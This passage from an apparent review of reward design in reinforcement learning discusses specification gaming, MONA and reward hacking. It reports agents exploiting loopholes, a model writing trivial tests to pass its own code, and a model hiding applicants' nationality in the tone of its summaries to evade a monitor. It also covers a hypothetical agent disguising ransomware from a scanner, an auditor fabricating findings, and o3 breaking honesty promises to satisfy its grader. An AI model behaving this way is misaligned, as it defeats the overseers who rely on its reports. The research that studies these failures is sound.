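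When every score is 0 or 1, taking the minimum is the same as requiring every step to be right, as ProRubric does within a group of criteria. Both methods give up some of the early feedback that makes step rewards attractive. For example, a response might meet the first of three criteria 10 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent of the time. If the scores are summed, meeting the third adds a third of the group's points. If the group earns points only when all three are met, meeting the third adds an average of 9 per cent of the points (0.1 × 0.9), assuming the criteria are independent.

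### Paying the bonus only for a right answer

Lin and colleagues fixed their reward by giving the format bonus only to correct answers. A correct answer earned 1 in the right format and 0.8 otherwise, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Correctness and the format score then both rose steadily.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, tested the same idea on a model that judges which of two long answers is better and can look up evidence with search tools. It received a reward for the right verdict and a bonus for choosing suitable tools. They compared three versions:

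| Reward | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | avoided the tools, guessed from memory and judged noticeably worse |
| Verdict plus bonus, always paid | searched far too much |
| Verdict plus bonus, paid only for a right verdict | used the tools and judged well |

Doubling the conditional bonus made no statistically significant difference. The open reward allowed the model to use its tools, but the model learned to guess instead, presumably because a guess between two answers is right half the time. The bonus led it to a better strategy that it had not found under the open reward.

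A conditional bonus prevents a wrong answer from earning more than a right one, but it can still change which strategy earns the most on average. Under Lin and colleagues' reward, a strategy that always answers correctly but in the wrong format averages 0.8. A strategy that keeps to the format but answers correctly only 85 per cent of the time averages 0.85, so a perfect learner would choose it and give up 15 per cent of its correct answers. The bonus also has no effect until the model gets an answer right, because wrong answers all earn zero. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by first training their model on successful searches and then leaving out questions that were too hard. Hu and colleagues avoided it because their model could get half its verdicts right by chance.

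### When rewards for steps helped

Another solution is to limit the weight of the step rewards. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to persuade a simulated person, played by another language model. After each turn, they measured how likely the simulated person was to answer "yes" to three questions, such as whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. The persuader earned a reward for any increase in that likelihood, and a larger reward at the end that depended on the simulated person's decision and the persuader's strategy.

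| Weight of the step reward | Full acceptance in 120 test conversations |
|---|---|
| 0 (final reward only) | 35.8% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 30.0% |
| Step reward only | 19.2% |

With only the final reward, all four conversations in a group often had the same outcome, so the model learned nothing from them. Adding the step reward gave these conversations different scores. When the step reward had a weight of 1, the persuader made its listener just as receptive as at a weight of 0.5 but won full agreement much less often.

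The step reward is based on the change in a score, as in potential-based shaping, but the score isn't reset to zero when the conversation ends. The best policy can therefore change, as with the final states in Grześ's example, and shift towards leaving the listener in a good mood without a decision. Liu and colleagues point this out. They trained only one model at each weight, so the best weight is uncertain. The result also may not carry over to real people.

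### New strategies, or old ones more often?

R1-Zero's success seems to show that an outcome reward lets a model discover ways of reasoning that nobody taught it. It may instead have made the model use, more reliably, what it had already picked up from text. Yue and colleagues raised this objection in 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*

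Yue and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A base model with a 2 per cent chance per attempt will usually fail on a single try, but has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success in 100. In their tests, models trained with outcome rewards did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made existing solutions more likely but lost some of the rarer ones.

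Two replies appeared the same year. Wen and colleagues objected that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts they tested. *ProRL*, from Nvidia, trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some of these tasks that its base model failed on every attempt. Yue and colleagues' finding therefore describes the training runs they examined and doesn't establish a general limit on outcome rewards.

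Both sides can be right because of how GRPO works. Each update can only strengthen something the model has just done, but updates build on each other. Suppose a solution needs three unusual moves, each with a 1 per cent chance. The base model makes all three in one attempt in a million, so training on that problem alone would almost never get started. If each move also helps with some easier problem, training on those problems might raise each chance to 50 per cent, and the model would then make all three in one attempt in eight. Whether this counts as a new strategy or an old one made more likely is partly a matter of definition, but in practice the model can now solve a problem that it could not solve before.

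Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek attribute much of their result to the base model. They write that its training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions, and that some of the web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. The rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent is in average success per attempt, so it can't show how many of the problems the base model would have solved given a thousand tries at each.

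The experiments from 2026 give mixed evidence. In QuarkMedSearch, training on examples of successful searches raised the medical score from 40.7 to 52.2, and reinforcement learning then added only 3.5 points. On a separate Chinese search test, the average number of tool calls behind a correct answer fell from 28 to 24, which looks more like refining an existing skill than finding a new one. The persuasion model changed more. It learned to open about 80 per cent of conversations with questions about the listener's concerns, and then to move on to concrete plans and requests for a decision, although no reward specified this order. Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, followed a similar pattern without any such training. The strategy was therefore new to the small model at most, and even that model may have used it on rare occasions before training.

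## When is it safer to give an agent less freedom?

An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal may find a solution nobody had thought of, but it may also find a way to earn the reward without doing the task. *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective but misses the intended outcome. For example, a student rewarded for good homework might copy someone else's answers. Because training works only with the reward, it strengthens a brilliant solution and a loophole equally if both earn the same amount. A commenter on the forum copy of *Specification gaming* noted that designers don't want to tell the agent how to do the task but still want it to do the task correctly.

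### Loopholes under goal-only rewards

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps. After a short preparation phase, the hiders received a reward of +1 at each step if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, the reward function did not specify how to hide or seek.

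The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to climb over the barricades with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place first. After that, the seekers began riding boxes across the floor to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent move while holding a box, even if it was standing on that box. Some hiders also pushed ramps out of the play area through the walls. The same reward produced both the barricades and the box-riding, and it did not require a winning move to work with real boxes and walls.

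Joel Lehman, one of the inventors of novelty search, and colleagues collected similar cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018):

| Rewarded goal | What evolved | What the goal left out |
|---|---|---|
| High average speed over the ground | tall, rigid creatures that fell over | the creature should keep moving |
| A high centre of gravity, as a measure of jumping | tall creatures that stood still | the creature should leave the ground |
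| A list with no numbers out of order | a program that returned an empty list | the list should keep its numbers |
| Little force on a landing aircraft | a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero | the force should be physically possible |
| Winning a board game on an unlimited board | moves so far away that opposing programs ran out of memory | the win should come from better play |

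The same collection includes a welcome surprise from a team that wanted a six-legged robot to have many gaits, so that it could switch to another if a leg broke. They assumed that every gait needed at least one foot on the ground, but the search found one in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows. A reward for normal stepping would have ruled that gait out.

Designers can close a loophole once they see it, but the fix may open another. In the jumping task, the researchers changed the measure to how high the lowest part of the body rose. Tall creatures then toppled over and swung that part into the air as they fell.

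### The case for approving each step

These repairs depend on someone noticing the fault. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that people may no longer notice faults once agents use strategies that experts can't evaluate. Their example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder, and top players only later understood that it was brilliant. Go has an exact definition of winning, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. If the reward function is flawed, a baffling strategy that earns a high reward could be a discovery or a loophole, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

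One proposal is to supervise the process instead of the outcome. People divide a task into steps they understand and judge the work at each step directly. Supporters argue that this is safer because the agent has no outcome measure to game. They also argue that it would make AI more useful for long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, where nobody can check the outcome in time to reward it.

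The strongest form of the argument is that an agent has no incentive to find a plan nobody foresaw if each step earns reward only because a person understands why it is useful. Such a plan would earn the agent nothing extra.

Ordinary step rewards don't achieve this, because an agent can still benefit from a harmless-looking step that makes a later reward easier to get. For example, a programming agent might write correct but trivial tests, get rewarded for them, and then get the full reward for bad code that passes the tests.

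### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues' method stops later rewards from influencing earlier steps. MONA stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. The agent chooses each action a in state s to maximise

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent carries out the task from start to finish.
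2. The overseer scores each action by its expected usefulness, without looking at what actually came of it.
3. The training program cuts the episode into single steps and treats each one as a complete episode.
4. It makes each action more or less likely according to that action's own score.

The agent can still learn long plans, but it relies on the overseer's foresight to do so. MONA uses the same formula as Cheng and colleagues' heuristic-guided method at λ = 0. Their method raises λ towards 1 so that the agent eventually stops relying on the estimate, whereas MONA keeps λ at 0 to prevent that.

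In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. This earns a reward of 1, and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box, push the other in, and then push in the blocking box as well.

Suppose the intended solution takes 6 moves and the trick takes 20. The intended solution earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the trick earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trick. Under MONA, an overseer who wants one box in the hole values a first move towards the hole at 0.95, because five moves would remain. A first move towards the camera would leave seven moves, so the overseer values it at 0.93. The agent therefore heads for the hole, since the overseer's values don't include the second box's reward.

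### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code earned reward for the share of tests it passed, with a small penalty for length.

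After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the "solution" returned its input unchanged. The MONA model's code did sort the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers, because Gemini was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often models would game their tests in normal use.

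In the loan setting, the model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers created the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

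The model given ordinary training scored above 0.4, although a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality found almost nothing. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

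The monitor probably didn't cause the hidden code. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. The model seems to have avoided mentioning nationality even before training.

Both methods received the same rewards at each step in these two settings, so rewarding steps was not enough to prevent the loopholes. Preventing them depended on whether a later reward could strengthen an earlier step.

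In Camera Dropbox, the researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Agents that looked further ahead were more likely to block the camera, but they also coped better with inaccurate approval. Without approval, an agent had to look further ahead to solve the task. In a separate test, an agent that always blocked the camera learned to push in only one box after retraining with MONA, so the method can stop an agent from using a loophole it has already found.

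### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA usually earns less measured reward than one trained to maximise total reward. How much less depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the value of the best possible continuation, MONA finds the best policy. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each state, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

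MONA can still miss a strategy that the expert can't reliably carry out. In the earlier example, an expert who gets the difficult step right one time in ten values the unusual method at 0.1 and the familiar one at 0.8. MONA would choose the familiar method, even though the agent might have learned the difficult step and scored 1. An overseer can relax this limit by estimating what the agent could achieve rather than what the expert could, but only if the overseer can recognise what the agent is able to do. Farquhar and colleagues think a move like AlphaGo's would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

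This also makes MONA harder to adopt. When a program can check the final answer, a developer who rewards outcomes may get a stronger model than a competitor who rewards only steps that people understand. Human judgement is also expensive, and some critics would use the limited amount available to specify the outcome better. Their objection is weaker for tasks with no outcome to check, such as long-range forecasts.

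Farquhar and colleagues suggest MONA for cases where even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable and the monitor might miss them. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent trained to make money with a computer discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If the developer penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognises it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they expected people to notice and fix most reward hacking before it did serious harm.

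Restricting an agent's actions can be simpler. For instance, a data-centre cooling controller can choose freely within a safe range. But an agent with general access to a computer can do the same damage in so many ways that a list of forbidden actions is unlikely to cover them all.

### Approval can be gamed too

MONA removes the agent's incentive to prepare later rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer now. A chatbot can flatter a user in a single reply, and a programming agent can, in one step, write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. A designer can make the steps smaller and easier to judge, but the overseer still has to judge each one correctly.

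The overseer may also want to see what an action leads to before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, where a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary and the result served as the approval. The agent soon learned to put nationality into the tone of the summary, because the fixed model responded to it. The safest approval in their scheme is based on whether the overseer could use the step to complete the task. Approval based on full outcomes is the least safe, because it amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Even a prediction market could bring the loophole back, since traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score.

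Judges can also be fooled when they don't see outcomes. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes a model that learned to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When a judge scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Having the judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better, although the researchers also had to include harmless targets to keep false alarms rare. The judge scored whole investigations, so this did not test step approval, but an overseer who scores steps could make similar mistakes.

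### When is a proxy unhackable?

Approval scores, step rewards and simple goal rewards are all proxies for what the designer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy's expected return while lowering the expected true return. The paper proves that when the agent may use any policy, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only in two trivial cases, when one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same return or when both rank all policies identically.

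Suppose a delivery robot can deliver a parcel intact, deliver it damaged, or fail to deliver it. The designer compares a reward for delivery only with one that gives 8 for delivery and 2 for gentle handling on the way:

| Result | True value | Delivery only | Delivery and gentle handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Damaged | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Not delivered | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both proxies are hackable, even though neither ever ranks a worse result above a better one. A robot that delivers the parcel intact 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise not at all, averages 7 in all three columns. If it switches to always delivering damaged parcels, its reward rises to 10 or 8, depending on the proxy, while its true value falls to 5.

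The general proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ F(s, a) R(s, a)

The expected return of a policy π is the sum of F(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions, where F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times π takes action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward for doing so. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some change in these frequencies raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. If a policy takes every action at least occasionally, slightly adjusting its action probabilities can produce a small change of this kind.

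The result applies to both open and regulative rewards. An open reward is hackable if it omits damage, and a regulative reward is hackable if it gives slightly the wrong weight to gentle handling. Adding potential-based shaping doesn't make a correct task reward hackable, but it can't fix an incorrect one.

Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies changes the result. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects another theorem by Skalse and colleagues, showing that for any finite list, apart from a degenerate case, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. If the delivery robot could only choose one of the three results and stick to it, the delivery-only reward would be such a proxy. The reward that includes gentle handling would also be unhackable, but only because it ranks the three results exactly as their true values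 do. But a neural network can vary its probabilities continuously, so a short list of policies doesn't describe what it can do in training.

The impossibility theorem shows only that some change would raise the proxy and lower the true value, not that training will end in a bad policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition of hackability from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under that definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward for a reference policy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it has a lower true return than the reference policy.

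The reference here is the robot with the 70 per cent success rate. Under the reward that includes gentle handling, the best policy always delivers parcels intact, so this reward is a safe proxy by the less strict definition. The delivery-only reward scores intact and damaged parcels equally, so a perfect learner could damage every parcel and do worse than the reference. The more prescriptive reward is therefore safer here, unless the robot can collect the handling bonus repeatedly by picking up the same parcel, as the bicycle-riding agent did by riding in circles.

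### What reward training selects for

An agent can also learn to pursue the reward itself, or the approval of whatever assigns it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intentions.

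To separate them, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The researchers applied this test to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

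| Version of o3 | Promise broken, grader rewards completion | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on style choices such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the model's preferences changed much less during training. In a separate test, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86.

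The effect may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that it did not appear in a replication attempt with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on checkable answers. This was a course project on one model, so it limits how far the o3 result generalises but does not refute it.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

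Suppose training consists of 10,000 updates, and each environment has its own useful habit. With 10 environments, each habit gets 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, each gets only 10, while reward-seeking, the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, can benefit from all 10,000. In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments.

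None of this work compares open rewards with regulative ones. A grader can score steps as well as final answers, so a model could become reward-seeking under either kind of reward. In a discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, one commenter suggests rewarding a good outcome only if the model reached it through principled reasoning. Another suggests scoring how well the whole chain of reasoning fits a written statement of the model's values. Neither proposal is tested in that discussion, and a reward-seeking model could learn to write the kind of reasoning that earns the score. High scores for approved steps would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it believes nobody is scoring its steps.

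## How can training keep both speed and freedom?

Besides using potential-based shaping, designers can try to speed up learning without permanently restricting the agent's strategy. They can change the step rewards during training, limit how much those rewards influence the agent, or make a goal-only reward easier to learn from.

### Removing hints and adding manners

The older practice is to fade out hints or drop them, as Rudin and colleagues did with their four-legged robot's early reward for moving towards the target. Once the hints are gone, they no longer affect which strategy is best, but the agent may already have settled on a worse one. The designer also has to guess how quickly to remove the hints.

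Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, add rewards during training instead. They divide the reward into a base reward, which helps the agent learn the task, and an auxiliary reward for how it moves, such as smoothly or with little effort:

r = (1 − w) r_base + w r_aux

Training starts with w = 0. When the base reward stops improving, w rises gradually to the value the designer wants. The program stores both parts of the reward for every past move, so it can recalculate the total and reuse old data as w changes.

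Suppose a skilled robot arm earns a base reward of 1 per step and loses 0.5 for effort, while a clumsy one earns 0.1 and also loses 0.5. An arm that doesn't move gets 0.

| Weight w | Skilled | Clumsy | Motionless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.125 | −0.35 | 0 |

At w = 0.25, skilled movement earns the most reward, but a beginner earns more by keeping still than by moving. Starting training with w = 0 removes that obstacle. At w = 0.75, keeping still earns the most reward even for a skilled arm, so no curriculum can help.

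The experiments fit this pattern. On four simulated arm tasks with w = 0.25, agents trained on the full reward from the start succeeded 62.1 per cent of the time, while two-stage agents succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time. At w = 0.75, both groups almost always failed. A mobile robot's success rate, averaged over three weights, rose from 52.4 to 65.8 per cent. The main comparisons used three runs per setting.

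Exactly when the switch happened mattered little as long as the first stage was long enough. On five test tasks, switching after 250,000 steps was too early, though it still worked better than using the full reward throughout. Freitag and colleagues also had to keep the mobile robot's reward for reaching the goal at full strength. When they reduced it along with the rest of the base reward, the robot could get more total reward by collecting behaviour rewards without reaching the goal.

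The curriculum only helps if the agent can learn the task in the first stage. In an earlier version, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2025) reported no benefit on tasks that the agents never learned. The base reward can also include step rewards, which still apply in the second stage. The method therefore postpones restrictions on how the agent moves but doesn't remove the designer's hints about how to do the task.

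### Using hints only while they help

A fixed schedule does not adjust to whether a hint is still useful. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem for curiosity rewards, which an agent earns for reaching unfamiliar states. These rewards can help the agent find a distant goal but can also distract it. In one small test world, the goal was at the top and coloured dots appeared in new places along a bottom corridor. The dots kept producing curiosity rewards, and agents that received these rewards did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone.

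Chen and colleagues' method, EIPO, maximises the sum of both rewards under a constraint:

maximise J(π) + I(π), subject to J(π) = the highest possible J

The program trains one policy on both a task reward and a curiosity reward. Nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance, so the program trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return as the standard. It multiplies the first policy's task reward by 1 + α, and raises α whenever that policy earns a lower task return than the second. When the first policy earns a higher task return, the program lowers α, which gives curiosity more weight.

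In tests on 61 Atari video games, a run with ordinary curiosity rewards had a 49 per cent chance of beating a run with the task reward alone, averaged over the games, so the curiosity rewards helped about as often as they hurt. EIPO had a 65 per cent chance of beating the task reward alone, and a 59 per cent chance of beating a method that faded curiosity out on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, which reduced curiosity's influence as a fade-out schedule would, but in some it fell. In the game Carnival, the score jumped late in training as curiosity regained influence. EIPO's gains were less consistent when curiosity was measured differently.

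Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, apply the idea to step rewards written by people, which they call heuristic rewards. Their method, HEPO, solves

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

H(π) is the heuristic return of policy π, and π_H is a policy trained only on the heuristic reward. HEPO trains π and π_H at the same time. Each collects half of the data, and both learn from all of it.

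Lee and colleagues used 29 simulated robot tasks, nine from the Isaac Gym collection and 20 that require two robot hands. Experts had written detailed heuristic rewards for all of them. In the table, 0 is the performance of a random policy and 1 is the performance of a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone. Each figure is the average of the middle half of the runs, so the heuristic reward scores slightly below 1.

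| Training method | Task performance |
|---|---|
| HEPO | 1.13 |
| Heuristic reward only | 0.98 |
| Task and heuristic rewards added together | 0.84 |
| Cheng and colleagues' shorter horizon | 0.70 |
| EIPO | 0.27 |
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.02 |

HEPO had a 62 per cent chance of beating the heuristic reward alone. Potential-based shaping worked badly, but the researchers used the experts' rewards as potentials. Nobody had designed those rewards for that purpose, so the result doesn't show that every potential would work badly.

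HEPO's constraint, J(π) ≥ J(π_H), guarantees less than it appears to, because a perfect learner would meet it even if the designer left it out. Let π be the policy with the highest J + H. Its J + H is at least as high as that of π_H. Since π_H has the highest H of all policies, J(π) must be at least as high as J(π_H).

In the earlier example, two bonuses of 1 gave the six-step route a higher total than the four-step route, 7.53 against 7.29, although its task return was only 5.90. HEPO would still choose the six-step route, because a policy that only collects bonuses earns no more than 5.90 from the task. EIPO's constraint would require the full task return of 7.29, so it would choose the four-step route.

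HEPO's advantage must therefore come from how it handles imperfect training. EIPO has the better guarantee in principle, but on the robot tasks its constraint was set by a policy trained on the task reward alone. That policy learned very little, so the constraint was easy to meet. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy.

Lee and colleagues also asked twelve graduate students to write reward functions for an arm that had to open a cabinet. HEPO outperformed ordinary training with nine of the twelve functions. With one of them, performance rose from 0.30 to 1.68, where 1 is the result with the experts' function. HEPO failed completely with the other three, two of which mistakenly rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. If the heuristic policy never opens the cabinet, any policy satisfies the constraint. HEPO also needs a task reward that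 a program can measure and enough memory to train two policies, which Lee and colleagues consider an obstacle for large language models.

### Limits instead of penalties

A penalty lets the agent trade a fault against a gain. If hitting the ground with its body costs a robot 2 points and the resulting shortcut gains 3, it will take the shortcut. A larger penalty might stop this, but it might also make a beginner afraid to move, like the car that stayed parked. A constraint sets a limit on the fault, whatever the agent could gain by exceeding it:

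maximise J(π), subject to C_k(π) ≤ d_k for every k

C_k(π) is the expected amount of the k-th fault and d_k is its limit.

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained seven simulated walking robots weighing 11 to 135 kilograms. They used three reward terms (following the commanded speed, low motor torque and smooth actions) and eleven constraints, including limits on joint angles, slipping and foot height. To move from one robot to another, they changed only one reward weight and adapted some limits to the robot's build. The limits were easier to choose than reward weights because most had a physical meaning, such as a minimum foot lift of 7 centimetres.

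Their method adds log(d_k − C_k)/t to the objective for each constraint, where C_k is the constrained quantity, d_k is its limit and t is a fixed number. This term barely affects a policy well within the limit but pushes back strongly near it. With d_k = 10 and t = 100, the size of the term's slope is 0.001 when C_k is 0 and 0.1 when C_k is 9.9. The logarithm is undefined at or beyond the limit, so the program temporarily relaxes any limit that an untrained policy breaks.

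The controllers also worked on two real four-legged robots, which walked over slippery hills, stairs and loose planks. Kim and colleagues recorded one of the robots walking outdoors for about 25 minutes. On average, 0.7 per cent of its joint angles were outside the permitted range, below the limit of 2.5 per cent. This kind of constraint limits how often something happens but doesn't forbid it entirely.

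Constraints can also limit an agent's strategies as much as rewards do. One of the eleven constraints required at least 75 per cent of foot contacts to match a chosen gait. The robot trotted or bounded depending on which pattern the researchers specified, so it could not discover its own gait.

*Constraints as Rewards* specified less of the movement when training the wheeled-legged robot Tachyon 3 to stand up. It constrained the pose only at the last step, along with limits on falls, body contact and fast leg swings. The robot stood up, while policies trained with five hand-written reward functions did not reach the target pose. One of those functions also rewarded the pose only at the end, so leaving the intermediate poses free can't fully explain the success. Automatically adjusting the constraint weights probably helped too.

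*CaT* (2024) takes a simpler approach, in which breaking a constraint can end the episode, so the agent loses its future rewards. This avoids the extra networks that many constrained methods need, and it produced a controller that took a real four-legged robot over stairs, a steep slope and a high platform. Ending an episode deters an agent only if it expects positive rewards from continuing, which Koenig and Liu's robot near the stairs did not.

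Some preferences have no natural limit. A designer may want a robot to use as little energy as possible without being able to say how much is too much. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, rank such preferences below safety and the goal. In simplified form, their score is

safety + safety × goal + safety × goal × comfort

with each part between 0 and 1. A car that has crashed has a safety score of 0 and gets nothing for comfort. A car that drives safely but makes no progress gets nothing for comfort either, so it can't replace driving with sitting still smoothly. In their experiments, which included real model racing cars, comfort requirements influenced the driving when they were compatible with safety and the goal, and had no effect when they conflicted.

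### Learning from failed attempts

Hindsight relabelling makes a goal-only reward easier to learn from by treating a failed attempt as a success at reaching a different goal. Suppose the charging robot stops three cells to the left of its charger. The program stores the attempt once with the charger as the goal and no reward, and again with the cell where the robot stopped as the goal and a reward for reaching it. The policy takes the goal as an input, so learning to reach nearby cells also helps it reach the charger.

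Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues introduced the method in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). In their simplest test, an agent had to turn one row of zeros and ones into another by flipping one digit at a time. DQN alone solved rows of up to 13 digits, but with relabelling it solved rows of 50.

The researchers then trained a simulated arm to push, slide, and pick up and place objects, with a reward that depended only on whether the object was at the target. The arm learned all three tasks with relabelling and none without it. In the pick-and-place task, half the attempts started with the object already in the gripper, although they later found this unnecessary if some targets were on the table.

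Adding step rewards made the results worse. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several rewards based on the object's distance from the target, but the arm failed to learn any of the tasks, with or without relabelling. One reason they suggested is that a policy that reduces the average distance may not be the one that most often finishes within the required range. Another is that an arm that loses reward for pushing the box the wrong way may learn not to touch it. However, they tried only simple functions of distance, and the more elaborate rewards that Popov and colleagues used for stacking bricks did work.

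Relabelling works only if the program can determine which goal an outcome would have satisfied. It can also reward the agent for lucky outcomes. If wind carries a thrown ball in random directions, relabelling counts every throw as a success at the spot where the ball landed, so the agent may overestimate its chance of hitting that spot again.

Demonstrations are another way to get early successes. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2018), Nair, McGrew and colleagues combined them with relabelling to teach a simulated arm to stack blocks. During training, the agent copied the demonstrator's action only where it estimated that action to have a higher value than its own choice, so it could stop copying once it had found something better.

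A demonstration still determines where the agent starts exploring. If every demonstration goes around the table, the robot may never try going underneath. The restriction lasts longer if the reward measures similarity to recorded movements. Kim and colleagues criticise such methods because they limit the robot to the kinds of motion in its examples.

### Keeping many good strategies

Most methods train an agent towards a single best strategy. Quality-diversity methods instead look for the best example of each of many kinds of behaviour. Like novelty search, they aim for variety, but they also improve the solutions they find.

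Cully, Clune and colleagues used such a method in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015) to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. They described each gait by the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground. With five levels for each of the six feet, this gave 5⁶ = 15,625 possible kinds of gait. The search then repeated these steps:

1. Take a gait from the collection and change it at random.
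2. Test the new gait in simulation and measure its speed.
3. Find the cell for its pattern of foot contacts.
4. Keep it if that cell is empty or holds a slower gait.

A slow but unusual gait therefore survives even if thousands of others are faster. After about 40 million simulated trials, the collection held around 13,000 gaits. The elbow-walking gait from the digital evolution stories came from this project, where it filled the cell for robots whose feet never touch the ground.

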